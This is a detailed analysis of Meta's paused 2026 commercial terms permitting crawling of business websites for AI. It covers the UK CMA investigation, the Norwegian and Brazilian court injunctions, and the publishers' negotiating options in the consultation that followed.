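A dominant company can abuse its position by excluding competitors or by exploiting the businesses and consumers that depend on it. The CMA suspects Meta of exploitation. The Competition Act lists "unfair trading conditions" among its examples of abuse, so the CMA would not have to prove that the terms kept rival AI companies or advertising businesses out of a market.

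The Court of Justice of the European Union considered unfair conditions of this kind in *BRT v SABAM* (1974). SABAM, the Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters and composers, required members to assign it their copyrights, including those in future works, and could keep exercising them for five years after a member left. The court accepted that the society needed a broad collection of rights to bargain with broadcasters. But it held that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations that its purpose did not strictly require and that unfairly limited its members' freedom to use their own copyright. It left the Belgian court to decide whether SABAM had done so.

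The ruling still matters in Britain because the CMA and the courts generally follow EU competition judgments from before 2021 unless they have a good reason not to. It also helps the publishers, since Meta already runs Pages without a licence to their archives. But SABAM's members gave up their rights altogether, while a newspaper that accepted Meta's clause could still license the same articles to other companies. Meta could argue that this left publishers with most of their freedom. The publishers would answer that giving a free licence to one of the largest potential buyers reduces what the others will pay.

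The CMA was particularly concerned that businesses would have no choice about "if or how" Meta used their content. Meta usually responds by pointing to robots.txt, but that file addresses only whether Meta uses the content. It gives a newspaper no control over what Meta does with a copy. The contract could provide that control, for example by allowing Meta to check prices on a subscription page but not to use anything else.

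The CMA also described the terms as allowing Meta to develop and provide its products "including its AI features". Meta's own account was narrower: it said the revised clause covered only advertising and business products. The CMA's description is not wrong, since many of those products use AI, but the CMA will have to determine which AI features the wording covers, because a customer service agent would harm publishers in different ways from a consumer chatbot.

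### Existing terms and the pause

Chapter II applies to a company's conduct, and Meta could reasonably argue that it has exploited nobody with a clause it never applied. That argument would not end the case, even if Meta paused or abandoned the revisions, because the CMA is also investigating the terms already in force.

The Self-Serve Ad Terms are the obvious contract for the CMA to examine, because they already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, apparently for training as well. The Commercial Terms of March 2024 contain much less to investigate, at least on scraping. The CMA refers to Meta's "commercial terms for businesses" without listing the contracts, but the case probably covers the ad terms, because the CMA names advertisers as well as publishers among those Meta may have exploited.

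This could make the investigation more useful to some publishers than the pause. The pause did not change the permission that a newspaper advertising on Instagram had already given Meta. If the CMA found that permission unfair, it could require Meta to remove or narrow it.

*CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta told Reuters there were "no grounds" for an investigation. A spokesperson said Meta had already committed not to change its terms without consulting publishers and others, and that it welcomed the chance to explain its approach to the CMA. The commitment reduces the immediate risk from the revisions, but it does not answer the CMA's question about the existing terms, and Meta could still impose a clause that publishers had opposed throughout the consultation.

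### Interim measures, outcomes and timetable

During the investigation, the CMA can impose interim measures if it considers them urgently necessary to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest. Meta would first have a chance to respond. British competition authorities have rarely used this power. In 2006, the CMA's predecessor ordered the London Metal Exchange not to extend its trading hours, then withdrew the order within a few months after receiving new evidence.

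With the revisions on hold, the CMA would struggle to show that it urgently needed to block them. The existing ad terms would also be hard to call an emergency, since they had applied for more than a year. But the open case gives publishers some protection, because if Meta announced a new start date, the CMA could move to interim measures without first launching an investigation.

The CMA expects to carry out "rapid initial information gathering" and talk with Meta and others from October 2026 to January 2027. It has set no date for a final decision and warns that this timetable may change. By the end of this first stage in January, the CMA will probably know whether it has enough evidence to continue.

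The CMA could then close the case. If it provisionally concludes that Meta has broken the law, it can issue a statement of objections, which sets out its case against the company. Meta would have the right to reply before any final decision. If the CMA found abuse, it could order changes to the contracts and fine Meta up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum would be about $20 billion based on 2025 revenue, though fines are usually far lower. Publishers could also rely on the finding if they sued for damages.

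The CMA can also close a Competition Act case more quickly by accepting binding commitments from the company, without deciding whether it broke the law. It did this with Meta in November 2023, after investigating whether the company used data from its advertisers to help Facebook Marketplace compete with them. Meta agreed to let competing advertisers opt out of this use of their data. A similar agreement about crawling could give publishers an enforceable right to refuse it and still keep their accounts, which robots.txt and Meta's public assurances do not.

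Cardell did not mention commitments, but such an agreement would fit her stated aim of a "swift and satisfactory resolution". Commitments can take a long time to agree, as in the Marketplace case, which took more than two years. They also do not include a ruling that the earlier conduct was illegal, so publishers seeking damages would have to prove the abuse themselves.

### The digital markets powers

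Bamber wanted the CMA to use a different law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Parliament passed it partly because cases under the 1998 Act are slow and usually deal with harm after it has begun. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can give "strategic market status" to a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then write rules of conduct for that company, including rules about fair terms, without proving an abuse each time.

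The CMA had not designated Meta, so Tobitt reported on 21 October that it could not take formal action to stop the new terms. This was true under the 2024 Act, but the 1998 Act applies to any dominant company, whether or not it has been designated. The CMA used the 1998 Act nine days later, and Cardell called its powers the "most appropriate" available.

Designation could not have happened in time. The CMA's board is due to consider its next proposals in spring 2027, and a designation investigation can take nine months. Even if the board chose Meta immediately, a decision might not come until around the start of 2028, and the CMA would still have to consult on any rules.

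The newer law could still give publishers more in the long run. The CMA designated Google's search business under it in October 2025. Three months later it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of its AI-generated search summaries without disappearing from ordinary results. A comparable rule for Meta would let a publisher keep its Facebook Page without giving Meta permission to use its website, and would apply to future versions of the terms as well as the one Meta put on hold.

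## Court orders against the terms in Norway and Brazil

Media organisations in Norway and Brazil went to court instead of waiting for a competition regulator to act. On 28 October, Oslo District Court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids something until a court has decided the dispute. A civil court in São Paulo issued a broader order on 3 November, two days before Meta paused the terms.

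### The Norwegian application

Ten companies asked the Oslo court to stop the terms until a court had ruled on whether the terms were lawful. *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten* (Tomter and Aasen, 2026) lists them: the public broadcaster NRK, the commercial broadcaster TV 2, the publishing groups Schibsted, Amedia, Polaris, Aller and Mentor Medier, the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv*, the news agency NTB, and *Hordaland Folkeblad*, a local newspaper in western Norway. Tomter and Aasen work for NRK, so they were reporting on their employer's case.

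The companies' trade association, Mediebedriftenes Landsforening (MBL), coordinated the case but was not an applicant, according to Colliander (2026), in *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta*. Its chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, publicly presented the companies' argument that Meta would use their investment in journalism to build AI services that competed directly with them.

NTB does not post directly on Facebook or Instagram, but its customers do, and they also publish its reports. A newspaper that accepted the terms for its business account could have opened those reports to Meta's crawlers without NTB's consent. NRK's legal director, Olav Nyhus, raised a similar concern, pointing out that NRK's web pages contain material whose rights belong to other people.

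When the reporters asked Nyhus why NRK did not end its agreement with Facebook and Instagram, he said it was not so easy. NRK has a duty to reach the public, and he said the media had come to depend on these services to do it. This argument is stronger for a national broadcaster than for a small newspaper. *Fjell-Ljom*, the local paper in Røros, has decided to cut all ties with Meta from 1 January 2027.

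Nyhus also said that Meta was destroying the whole economic basis of journalism. This criticism applies more to the other applicants than to NRK, which is state-funded and does not sell subscriptions. Schibsted, for example, has a partnership with OpenAI under which several of its newspapers supply news to ChatGPT. A free licence for Meta could make such deals harder to sell.

MBL made three demands of Meta alongside the court case:

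1. The contract should commit Meta to respecting technical reservations such as robots.txt.
2. Any use of journalism for AI training should require a separate, voluntary agreement with payment.
3. Meta should not punish outlets that refuse by reducing their reach or excluding them.

Amedia's version of the second demand also covered AI services, according to EconoTimes' *Norwegian Media Groups Seek Court Order Pausing Meta Terms* (2026). The companies asked the court only to keep the existing contract in place, not to grant these demands. Keeping the contract would at least give Meta a reason to negotiate.

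### What the companies had to show

Norway's Dispute Act normally requires an applicant for a preliminary injunction to show that it probably has a legal claim against the other side and probably has a good reason not to wait for a full trial. That reason can be that the applicant needs a temporary arrangement to avoid considerable damage or inconvenience, or that the defendant's conduct would make the claim much harder to enforce later. The court must refuse an injunction if the harm to the defendant would be clearly out of proportion to what the applicant stands to gain.

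This test suited the companies better than the European Commission's test for interim measures under competition law, because a Norwegian court can act to prevent damage to the applicants themselves. The companies could argue that they would never get their articles out of a trained model. The balance of harm also favoured them, since Meta had just chosen to keep its existing terms for three more weeks.

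Their legal claim rested mainly on competition law. Vindfeld accused Meta of abusing a dominant position, and Nyhus called its conduct and terms a clear breach of competition law. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which applies the same basic competition rules. The Norwegian Competition Act also bans such abuse and lists unreasonable business terms as an example. A company can rely on that ban in court without first persuading the Norwegian Competition Authority to investigate.

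Copyright seems to have been secondary. The companies' rights in their articles, and their duties to agencies and photographers, help to explain why the terms would harm them. But the companies could win on competition law without a ruling on whether training on an article infringes copyright, and without showing that Meta had copied anything, which would have been difficult before the terms took effect.

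The timing of the application also mattered. Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer, had told Nieman Lab that Meta's postponement might be a way to reduce the risk of injunctions, because courts can decide that a matter is not urgent if the people affected wait too long. Publishers who spent the extra weeks listening to Meta's explanations could have weakened their case. The Norwegian companies' application was public by the morning of 27 October, four days after the postponement.

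### The Oslo order

The court ruled for the companies the next day. ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) quotes the central sentence of the order, which forbids Meta Platforms Ireland Limited from putting the change to Meta's commercial terms into effect until a court makes a final ruling on whether it is lawful. The Irish company was the right one to bind because it is the subsidiary that contracts with Meta's European users.

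The Norwegian word for "finally" here, *rettskraftig*, describes a decision that the parties can no longer challenge by an ordinary appeal. A ruling in the main case, whether for or against Meta, would not be final while an appeal was pending. If both sides fought the case through the higher courts, the injunction could last for years, although a court could lift it earlier.

The court wrote that the companies "risk losing control" of editorial content built up over many years, according to Dagens PS's *Norsk domstol stoppar Meta* (2026). That risk is a reason for a quick order. Damages awarded later might not be enough, since money would not restore a newspaper's power to decide who uses its archive.

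On the competition claim, the court accepted that Meta was dominant in the relevant market and that the terms were unreasonable, according to a summary by MBL in Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), *Norske mediehus vant frem mot Meta i retten*. MBL had organised the case and had an interest in presenting the victory as broad. Its summary is still plausible, because a Norwegian court would not normally grant an injunction on this basis unless it thought both points probable. The court also found Meta dominant much faster than a regulator such as the CMA could.

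Meta may not have had a chance to defend itself. The court ruled less than a day and a half after NRK reported the application, so it probably held no oral hearing, though it may have invited a short written reply. Norwegian courts can decide without a hearing when they consider delay dangerous. If this court did so, its view of Meta's market power deserves less weight, because nobody had argued Meta's side. The danger was also not immediate, since 20 November was more than three weeks away.

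A defendant can demand a hearing in the same court after an order is made without one, and Meta could also challenge the order in a higher court. It does not appear to have done either. On the day of the order, Meta promised to consult the industry before changing its terms, and after the pause in November it had little to gain from fighting to introduce them in Norway.

*Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (Skipperø, 2026) adds that Meta had to pay NOK 1.2 million (a little over $100,000) in legal costs. Norwegian courts usually make the losing side pay the winner's costs, so this was not a punishment. The order does not seem to carry a daily fine. If Meta broke the order, the companies would probably have to go back to court to enforce it.

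### Who the Norwegian order protects

Norwegian civil rulings generally bind only the parties to a case. On that basis the order protects only the ten applicants, although the sentence that ABC Nyheter quotes does not mention this limit. The applicants publish a large share of Norway's newspapers, but a local paper outside these groups, or a bakery with a Facebook Page, could not be sure of relying on the order. MBL stressed that the terms could apply to any Norwegian business with a Facebook or Instagram page, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026).

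Meta might have found it awkward to keep ten companies on the old contract while moving their competitors to the new one. It would have had to identify every Page and advertising account belonging to the applicants and their many local titles. It might have preferred to delay the change for the whole country, but the order probably did not require that.

The order also had no direct effect in Sweden, where publishers welcomed it. Johan Taubert, head of the Swedish publishers' association TU, said that Meta's strength made it hard for media companies to refuse the terms without risking traffic, readers and subscriptions. His association and the Swedish Union of Journalists had asked the Swedish Competition Authority and the government to clarify quickly whether the terms complied with Swedish and EU law. For Schibsted, which publishes newspapers in both countries, the order could have protected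 *VG* in Norway but not *Aftonbladet* in Sweden.

Even the ten applicants gained less than the headlines suggested. The order stops Meta from changing a contract, but it does not stop Meta's crawlers from visiting open web pages, as they already did. It also does not affect any crawling permission the applicants had already given as advertisers under the Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025. Because the order refers to "commercial terms", it may not cover the planned revision of those ad terms.

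In the opinion column *Metas halsgrep om norsk media løsner*, Trampe (2026) thought the order showed that Norwegian courts could deal with disputes against large technology companies at an early stage. But he compared it to prising one little finger off the throat of the Norwegian press. Publishers had complained for years that they needed Facebook for clicks, and they still needed it after the ruling.

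Trampe advised the industry to go back to Oslo District Court every time Meta tried something similar. This could work against a new contract, because Meta has to announce one before it takes effect, but it could work less well against a hidden change in how Meta ranks newspapers' posts. He also suggested that Norwegian media build a shared service where readers could find and discuss their articles. If it succeeded, it would reduce their dependence on Meta more than an injunction could, but they would have to persuade readers to use it.

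### The São Paulo order

Three trade associations brought the Brazilian case: ANJ for newspapers, ABERT for radio and television broadcasters, and ANER for magazine publishers. On 3 November Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem of the 44th Civil Court of São Paulo granted them a *liminar*, a temporary order that a judge can make at the start of a case. The fullest account is ANJ's own, *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (Gama, 2026).

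Dezem suspended part of the Commercial Terms that Meta planned to introduce on 20 November. He also forbade Meta to collect or use the content of the associations' members without authorisation, including to develop and train AI systems. He ordered Meta to keep the members' accounts, pages and tools fully working, and not to block, restrict or punish members that refused the new terms.

The conditions for urgent relief in Brazil are much the same as in Norway. The applicant has to show that its claim is probably right, and that waiting would cause damage or make the eventual judgment useless. The judge may act before the defendant has replied, and often does so in a *liminar*. Dezem may therefore have heard only the associations' side.

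He found signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse, and stressed that reproducing or commercially exploiting a protected work requires the owner's authorisation. Meta could answer that the new terms would have given it that authorisation. To reject that argument, a judge has to examine how Meta proposed to obtain the authorisation.

### A contract that publishers could not negotiate

Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, describes the suspended provision as part of a *contrato de adesão*, a standard-form contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. The provision made keeping an account conditional on letting Meta collect data.

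Standard-form contracts are legal in Brazil, but the Civil Code protects the weaker side. A court must interpret ambiguous wording in favour of the party that did not write it. A clause is void if it makes that party give up in advance a right that follows from the nature of the deal. A newspaper could use the rule on ambiguity against the phrase "advertising and business products", which Meta never defined.

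Copyright law helps the associations more. Brazil's statute requires the owner's prior and express authorisation to reproduce a work, and requires courts to interpret copyright contracts narrowly. A newspaper that accepted Meta's terms merely by posting a link on 20 November would not appear to have expressly licensed its archive. Brazil also has no general fair use defence of the kind Meta used in *Kadrey*, so a doubtful licence would leave Meta in a weaker position there than in California.

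Meta still has arguments for a full trial. Newspaper and television companies have lawyers and can understand a contract, unlike many consumers. Meta also announced the change in advance and narrowed the clause after complaints. These points make the terms look less like a trap but do not answer the objection that publishers had to accept the whole contract or leave. The permission also covered material publishers had never placed on Meta's services, which Gama says was one of the associations' concerns.

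### The ban on penalties and the daily fine

The duty to keep accounts working means that a member can refuse the collection of its content and still use its Page and Ads Manager. Without that duty, Meta could have obeyed the ban on scraping and then closed the account of any newspaper that refused the new terms. The newspaper would have kept control of its articles but lost its followers and its advertising. MBL and the World Association of News Publishers had wanted Meta to offer a similar arrangement voluntarily.

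It is less clear whether the order protects a newspaper's reach. "Restrictions" could include a decision to show its posts to fewer people, but a publisher that suspected this could probably prove it only if the judge ordered Meta to disclose data.

Meta must pay R$1 million (roughly $200,000) for each day it disobeys, up to R$100 million. The maximum is large by the standards of a Brazilian newspaper, but Meta took in about as much in an average hour in 2025, so the fine is weak as a purely financial deterrent. However, Brazilian judges can raise such fines if they prove too small, and openly defying a court would hurt Meta in the rest of the case.

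Meta could appeal to the São Paulo Court of Justice, normally within 15 working days of receiving formal notice. It is unclear whether Meta did so. An appeal would have served more purpose than in Norway, because the Brazilian order restricts how Meta uses content as well as which contract it introduces, and the pause did not remove the restriction on using content.

### Differences between the two orders

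| | Norway | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2026 | 3 November 2026 |
| Applicants | Ten media companies, coordinated by MBL | Three associations, acting for their members |
| Main legal basis | Abuse of a dominant position | Copyright and contractual abuse |
| What Meta may not do | Introduce the change to its commercial terms | Apply the suspended terms, use members' content without authorisation, or penalise members that refuse |
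| Financial penalty for disobedience | Apparently none set in advance | R$1 million a day, up to R$100 million |
| Duration | Until a final decision on whether the change is lawful | Until the final judgment in the case |

The legal basis affects what the claimants in each country would have to prove at trial. The Norwegian companies need to show that Meta dominates a market, which usually takes economic evidence. The Brazilian associations can concentrate on who owns the articles and whether the owners agreed to their use, so their case could succeed even if Meta had strong competitors.

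The Norwegian injunction concerns a particular change to the contract, so the companies might have to apply again if Meta wrote a substantially different clause. Dezem's ban on unauthorised collection and use does not depend on the October text, so it should continue to protect the members under any new wording.

That ban may also cover the AI training on public web pages that Meta was doing before October. If Brazilian law requires express authorisation, a newspaper's failure to block a crawler in robots.txt does not count as permission, and Meta would have to stop training on members' open pages. Meta could reply that members who advertise had already given permission in the Self-Serve Ad Terms. The associations would then have to challenge the older contract too, by arguing that it is as much a standard-form contract as the new one.

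ANJ calls the Brazilian order the first known decision in the world granted to a coalition of media associations against the terms. The Norwegian order, which Gama's article mentions, came six days earlier, but the applicants there were individual companies, while in Brazil the associations brought the case themselves. NRK and MBL had made the broader claim that Norway was, as far as they knew, the first country where anyone took the terms to court.

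ANJ's distinction is narrow, since MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) also describes an industry "acting collectively". But the distinction has practical consequences for small publishers. Marcelo Rech, ANJ's executive president, said the three associations represent thousands of outlets. A weekly newspaper in the Amazon that belongs to one of them can rely on the order without hiring a lawyer or appearing as a party. A Norwegian weekly outside the ten applicants would probably have had to bring its own case.

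### Temporary orders and final judgments

Neither court has finally ruled that Meta's terms are unlawful. Both judged the publishers' claims on limited evidence while deciding whether to keep things as they were. The judges could reach a different conclusion at trial, where Meta could bring economists to dispute its dominance in Norway, or argue in Brazil that a publisher can license its work by continuing to use a service.

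The applicants also took a financial risk, because in both countries a party that wins a temporary order and then loses the case may have to compensate the defendant for the loss the order caused. Meta would struggle to show much loss from the orders after 5 November, however, because it had voluntarily stopped the change everywhere by then.

Other courts do not have to follow either ruling. A German judge could find the Norwegian reasoning on dominance useful, since both countries have similar competition rules, but would still need evidence about the German market. The Brazilian reasoning would be harder to apply in the United States, where Meta can plead fair use and courts more readily treat continued use as consent.

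The courts may never rule in the main cases on whether the October terms would have been lawful. If Meta formally withdrew them, the Norwegian companies would have no pending change to challenge, and a court might see no reason to decide the question. The Brazilian associations would still have a claim to argue, because they had also asked the court to protect their members' work from unauthorised use.

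## From the promise to consult publishers to the indefinite pause

On 28 October, the day of the Oslo order, Andy Stone wrote on X that Meta had heard publishers' feedback and did not plan to change its policies without "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders". He said the talks might run past 20 November, "in which case we'd delay implementation of the updated terms", as Tameez quotes him.

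The promise was weaker than it sounded. "Do not plan to" describes an intention, although Meta called it a commitment two days later in its response to the CMA's investigation. Consultation also does not require agreement, so Meta could have listened to every trade association and then published the same clause. The delay was conditional too, so the terms could have started on 20 November if Meta had decided by then that it had consulted enough.

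### Two dates for the pause

Accounts of the dispute give different dates for the pause because people read Stone's statement differently. Bell, writing for Engadget the same day, reported only that Meta was considering a further delay. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, was already describing the delay as open-ended on 2 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026) that the CMA dates the halt to 28 October itself, saying Meta announced that day that it would stop the rollout while it consulted industry groups.

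Bell's reading is closest to what Stone wrote. The CMA's reading is understandable, since few people could have expected Meta to consult the world's news industry in three weeks. But a newspaper deciding whether to delete its Page still had a deadline of 20 November, and so did the judge in São Paulo, who suspended the terms on 3 November. If Meta had already paused them, the Brazilian associations would have found it harder to show that their request was urgent.

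### The notice of 5 November

Meta removed the condition on Thursday 5 November. It wrote in a Business Help Center notice that the updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026". It promised to share further news when available, gave no new date, and confirmed that its existing terms remained in effect.

The notice named four contracts: the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. Meta's October delay had expressly covered only the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms, so a shop that uploaded a product catalogue could now be sure its contract would not change either.

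Meta also took down the preview page with the proposed text. This made sense once the terms were no longer about to take effect, but businesses that heard of the dispute later could not read the proposed terms on Meta's site. Long extracts remain available in Rijo's articles and in the open letter from the News/Media Alliance. Publishers may need them to compare the next draft with the last one.

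A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that Meta wanted to "take our time to get this right". The Brazilian press saw more outside pressure behind the decision. Jornal de Brasília's *Meta suspende novos termos comerciais após críticas da imprensa global* (2026) presented the pause as following worldwide criticism and Meta's defeat in São Paulo two days earlier. The timing fits that account but doesn't prove that the Brazilian order was decisive, because Stone had already raised the possibility of a longer delay when the judge ruled.

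The court orders had at least made a single worldwide start date impractical. Pausing everywhere was simpler than keeping some publishers on the old contract. Meta also lost little by pausing, because it could go on crawling as before.

### What Meta may still do

The contracts in force give Meta different rights over a publisher's website depending on which of its services the publisher uses.

| What the publisher does | What the contracts in force let Meta do with its website |
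|---|---|
| Has only a Page, a WhatsApp channel or an Instagram business account | Nothing beyond what Meta could do without a contract |
| Buys ads through Ads Manager or a similar tool | Crawl its domains and URLs, including for training, according to Southern |
| Uses Meta's generative AI tools to make ads | Crawl the URLs it supplies, in connection with its own ads |
| Sells Meta a licence to its journalism | Whatever the licence allows, plus anything the publisher has granted as an advertiser |

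The pause only stopped Meta from adding a contractual defence against publishers that had never bought an ad. Meta could still crawl open web pages and defend its training as fair use.

Advertisers gained much less from the pause, since the ad terms that Southern describes stayed in force. If Meta had also dropped the word "train" from the new ad terms, the pause even kept advertisers under terms that gave Meta broader permission to train than the new ones would have.

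Some publishers may not know they have given this permission. Meta's ad terms have long required agencies to bind the advertisers they act for, so a newspaper whose agency runs its subscription campaigns could have accepted the terms without anyone in the newsroom seeing them. If a publishing group has advertised only one of its magazines, Meta might claim permission for only that magazine's website or for every site the group owns, depending on which company counts as the advertiser.

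For everyone else, robots.txt remains the main way to refuse. 日本時事新聞 reports, citing Meta's developer page, that Meta's crawlers may keep using the old version of the file for up to 24 hours after a change. A newspaper that blocks a crawler on Monday morning could still have that day's articles scraped. On the same page, Meta advises site owners to use robots.txt instead of non-standard methods such as "NoAI" tags, which are labels in a page's code meant to opt it out of AI training. A publisher that has relied only on such tags should not assume that Meta obeys them.

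The existing Commercial Terms also require a business to stop commercial use if it rejects an update. ConductAtlas has found this type of clause on 284 platforms. Unless Meta changes this requirement, publishers will face the same choice when the consultation ends as they did in October.

### The three-phase consultation

Meta published its plan for the consultation on 18 November. It said publishers and others were worried about how the terms would apply to its web crawlers, so it had paused them and would revise the draft after "deeper" talks. In October, Meta had postponed the terms to explain them, but it now accepted that the text itself would have to change. It did not say which clauses it would rewrite or what the old draft had allowed.

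The plan has three phases:

1. Meta listens to concerns about the draft and identifies the main issues. It had already begun briefing national and regional news organisations and international trade associations, and expected these conversations to continue for several months.
2. Meta considers what it has heard and revises the wording.
3. In early 2027, before any new terms take effect, Meta discusses the revised draft with publishers, other interested parties and regulators. It will also write a document explaining the terms.

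Meta warned that the process could take months. It promised the usual advance notice and time for businesses to review the final text, but set no start date. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a new draft.

The timetable is tight if Meta means to finish each phase before starting the next. A few months of listening from mid-November would last into the new year, and Meta plans to present its revised draft in "early 2027". Either the phases will overlap or the draft will come closer to March. Overlap need not be a problem, but publishers that wait to be asked could find that Meta has written most of the text without them.

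Small publishers are the most likely to miss the talks. A weekly newspaper that belongs to no trade association has no obvious way to join a briefing for associations and larger news organisations. Photographers and freelance writers also have an interest in the outcome, because their work appears on publishers' websites. Meta's "other interested parties" could include them and the shops and small businesses that the clause would have bound. But Stone had promised to consult "industry groups and leaders", and the concerns Meta cited came mainly from the news industry.

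In its first briefings, Meta explained how its crawlers work and which products it hoped the new terms would make possible. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance had asked to discuss both subjects. If Meta names the products, publishers can judge whether a narrower permission would be enough. For example, a customer service agent that needs current subscription prices does not need ten years of court reporting. Coffey had also asked for an opt-in separate from the business account and for respect for paywalls, but the November plan does not commit Meta to either.

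Meta again stressed that it follows robots.txt as described on its developer page. This is accurate but incomplete, because the page also lists exceptions. The exception that matters most to publishers worried about AI agents covers pages that a user has asked Meta to fetch.

If Meta drafts the explanatory document carefully, a publisher could use it to support a narrow reading of an ambiguous clause. But if the contract permits "any content" and the document mentions only product prices, Meta's lawyers could rely on the contract's broader wording. Publishers would be safer if the contract referred to the document and made it binding.

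日本時事新聞 points out that the CMA will be investigating the terms while Meta rewrites them. Publishers can therefore make the same arguments to both Meta and the CMA, and Meta has a reason to draft terms that the CMA would not consider exploitative. The timing could also help Meta, because a regulator with limited staff may prefer to wait for the new draft rather than pursue a case about the old one.

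### What publishers want in a revised text

In November, the German associations demanded a legally binding promise that Meta would abandon the changes rather than just pause them. Others have set out conditions for a new version, mainly payment, separate permission, identifiable crawlers and limits on use.

Publishers want to keep their business accounts without licensing their websites. Meta could allow this by replacing the crawling clause in the Commercial Terms with a Business Suite setting that permits crawling and is off by default. A shop that wanted its ads to show current prices could turn the setting on, and a newspaper could leave it off.

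Ads need an exception because Meta cannot let advertisers refuse checks of the pages their ads link to. The European Publishers Council's proposal would allow those checks but require Meta to ask separately for permission to do anything else.

A revised clause could name the permitted crawlers, require Meta's contractors to use the same names, and require Meta to announce any new crawler before using it. Publishers could then write their robots.txt rules in advance and search their server logs for those names.

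Japan offers a model for the disclosure part. A code from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat asks generative AI companies to publish the purpose, name and identifiers of their crawlers, and to disclose whether they respect paywalls and machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt. Five companies filed statements under the code on the first day, according to 日本時事新聞. Meta's developer page already provides some of this information, but Meta can rewrite that page at any time. A list in the contract would be harder to change without publishers noticing.

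Besides limiting the clause to product data, Meta could agree to delete its copies after a short time. An old price is of no use in an ad, so a deletion rule would hardly hinder Meta if its purpose is the one Stone described. It would also stop Meta from building an archive of a newspaper's reporting.

Publishers would still need an express ban on training and some way to check that Meta complies. A newspaper can see from its logs that a crawler has visited, but not what Meta did with the page. An independent auditor could examine how Meta stores the material and which teams can use it. Meta is likely to resist an audit more than a change of wording, because an audit would expose how it builds its products.

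In March 2026 Meta signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Times* of London. Search Engine Journal reports that the deal covers both answers in Meta AI and model training. Meta has therefore paid for permission to train on journalism while maintaining in court that it does not need permission. Publishers can use this in negotiations, but like Maria Pallante's argument about the clause, it does not refute Meta's legal position.

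The price is little guide to what a small publisher could expect. Search Engine Journal's article describes payment as a losing position for almost everyone who is not already huge. It argues that Meta has agreements with a few dozen of the biggest names in media, while its crawlers read everyone's sites. A local newspaper cannot negotiate as News Corp does, and drafting a contract with the paper might cost more than the licence is worth.

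Collective licensing could reduce that cost where competition law allows it. Danish publishers set up a joint organisation in 2021 to negotiate with technology companies. Publishers could also charge crawlers automatically. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system that lets a site set a price for each page a crawler requests. Both approaches depend on publishers being able to refuse. If Meta already had a free licence through the Commercial Terms, it would have no reason to pay a Danish collective or a per-page charge.

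### Accarrino's case for bargaining

Media executive Jon Accarrino saw the dispute as a chance to ask what news organisations should get in return for their content. In *Meta's AI grab meets resistance, presenting an opportunity for news media publishers*, a column he wrote for Editor and Publisher on 2 November, he asked whether the audience and traffic Meta provides are worth the training data it wants from publishers' sites. The terms were then still due to start on the 20th, and he advised publishers to treat the delay "as cover to work, not a reason to relax".

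The advice is even better after the pause, because publishers now have months instead of weeks to follow it. They can find out which of their companies have accepted the ad terms, check who owns the photographs on their sites and decide which of Meta's crawlers to block. A publisher that knows what it owns and what it has already licensed can make a more specific demand in the talks.

Whether the dispute will bring in money is less certain. Search Engine Journal's article is pessimistic because publishers used to supply content in exchange for traffic, and platforms that answer readers' questions themselves no longer send much. On that view, publishers are asking for payment just as they lose their other reasons to deal with Meta. But Accarrino's question can also be reversed. The less traffic Meta sends, the less a publisher loses by refusing, unless it also depends on Meta's ads.

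Publishers' new leverage is mostly legal. Meta showed in Canada that it could do without news, but it cannot easily ignore a Brazilian court or the CMA. Legal pressure helps publishers block unfavorable terms more than it helps them negotiate payment. Meta says it does not want news articles for its advertising and business products, so it could settle much of the dispute by exempting news sites from the clause. That would give publishers the protection they asked for without requiring Meta to pay them.

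To get paid, publishers would have to offer something Meta wants, such as current reporting for its chatbot, access to articles behind a paywall, or an archive it can train on without risking a lawsuit. News Corp had all of these to sell. A small local paper has them too, on a much smaller scale, and its best chance of a worthwhile price is probably to sell jointly with other papers.
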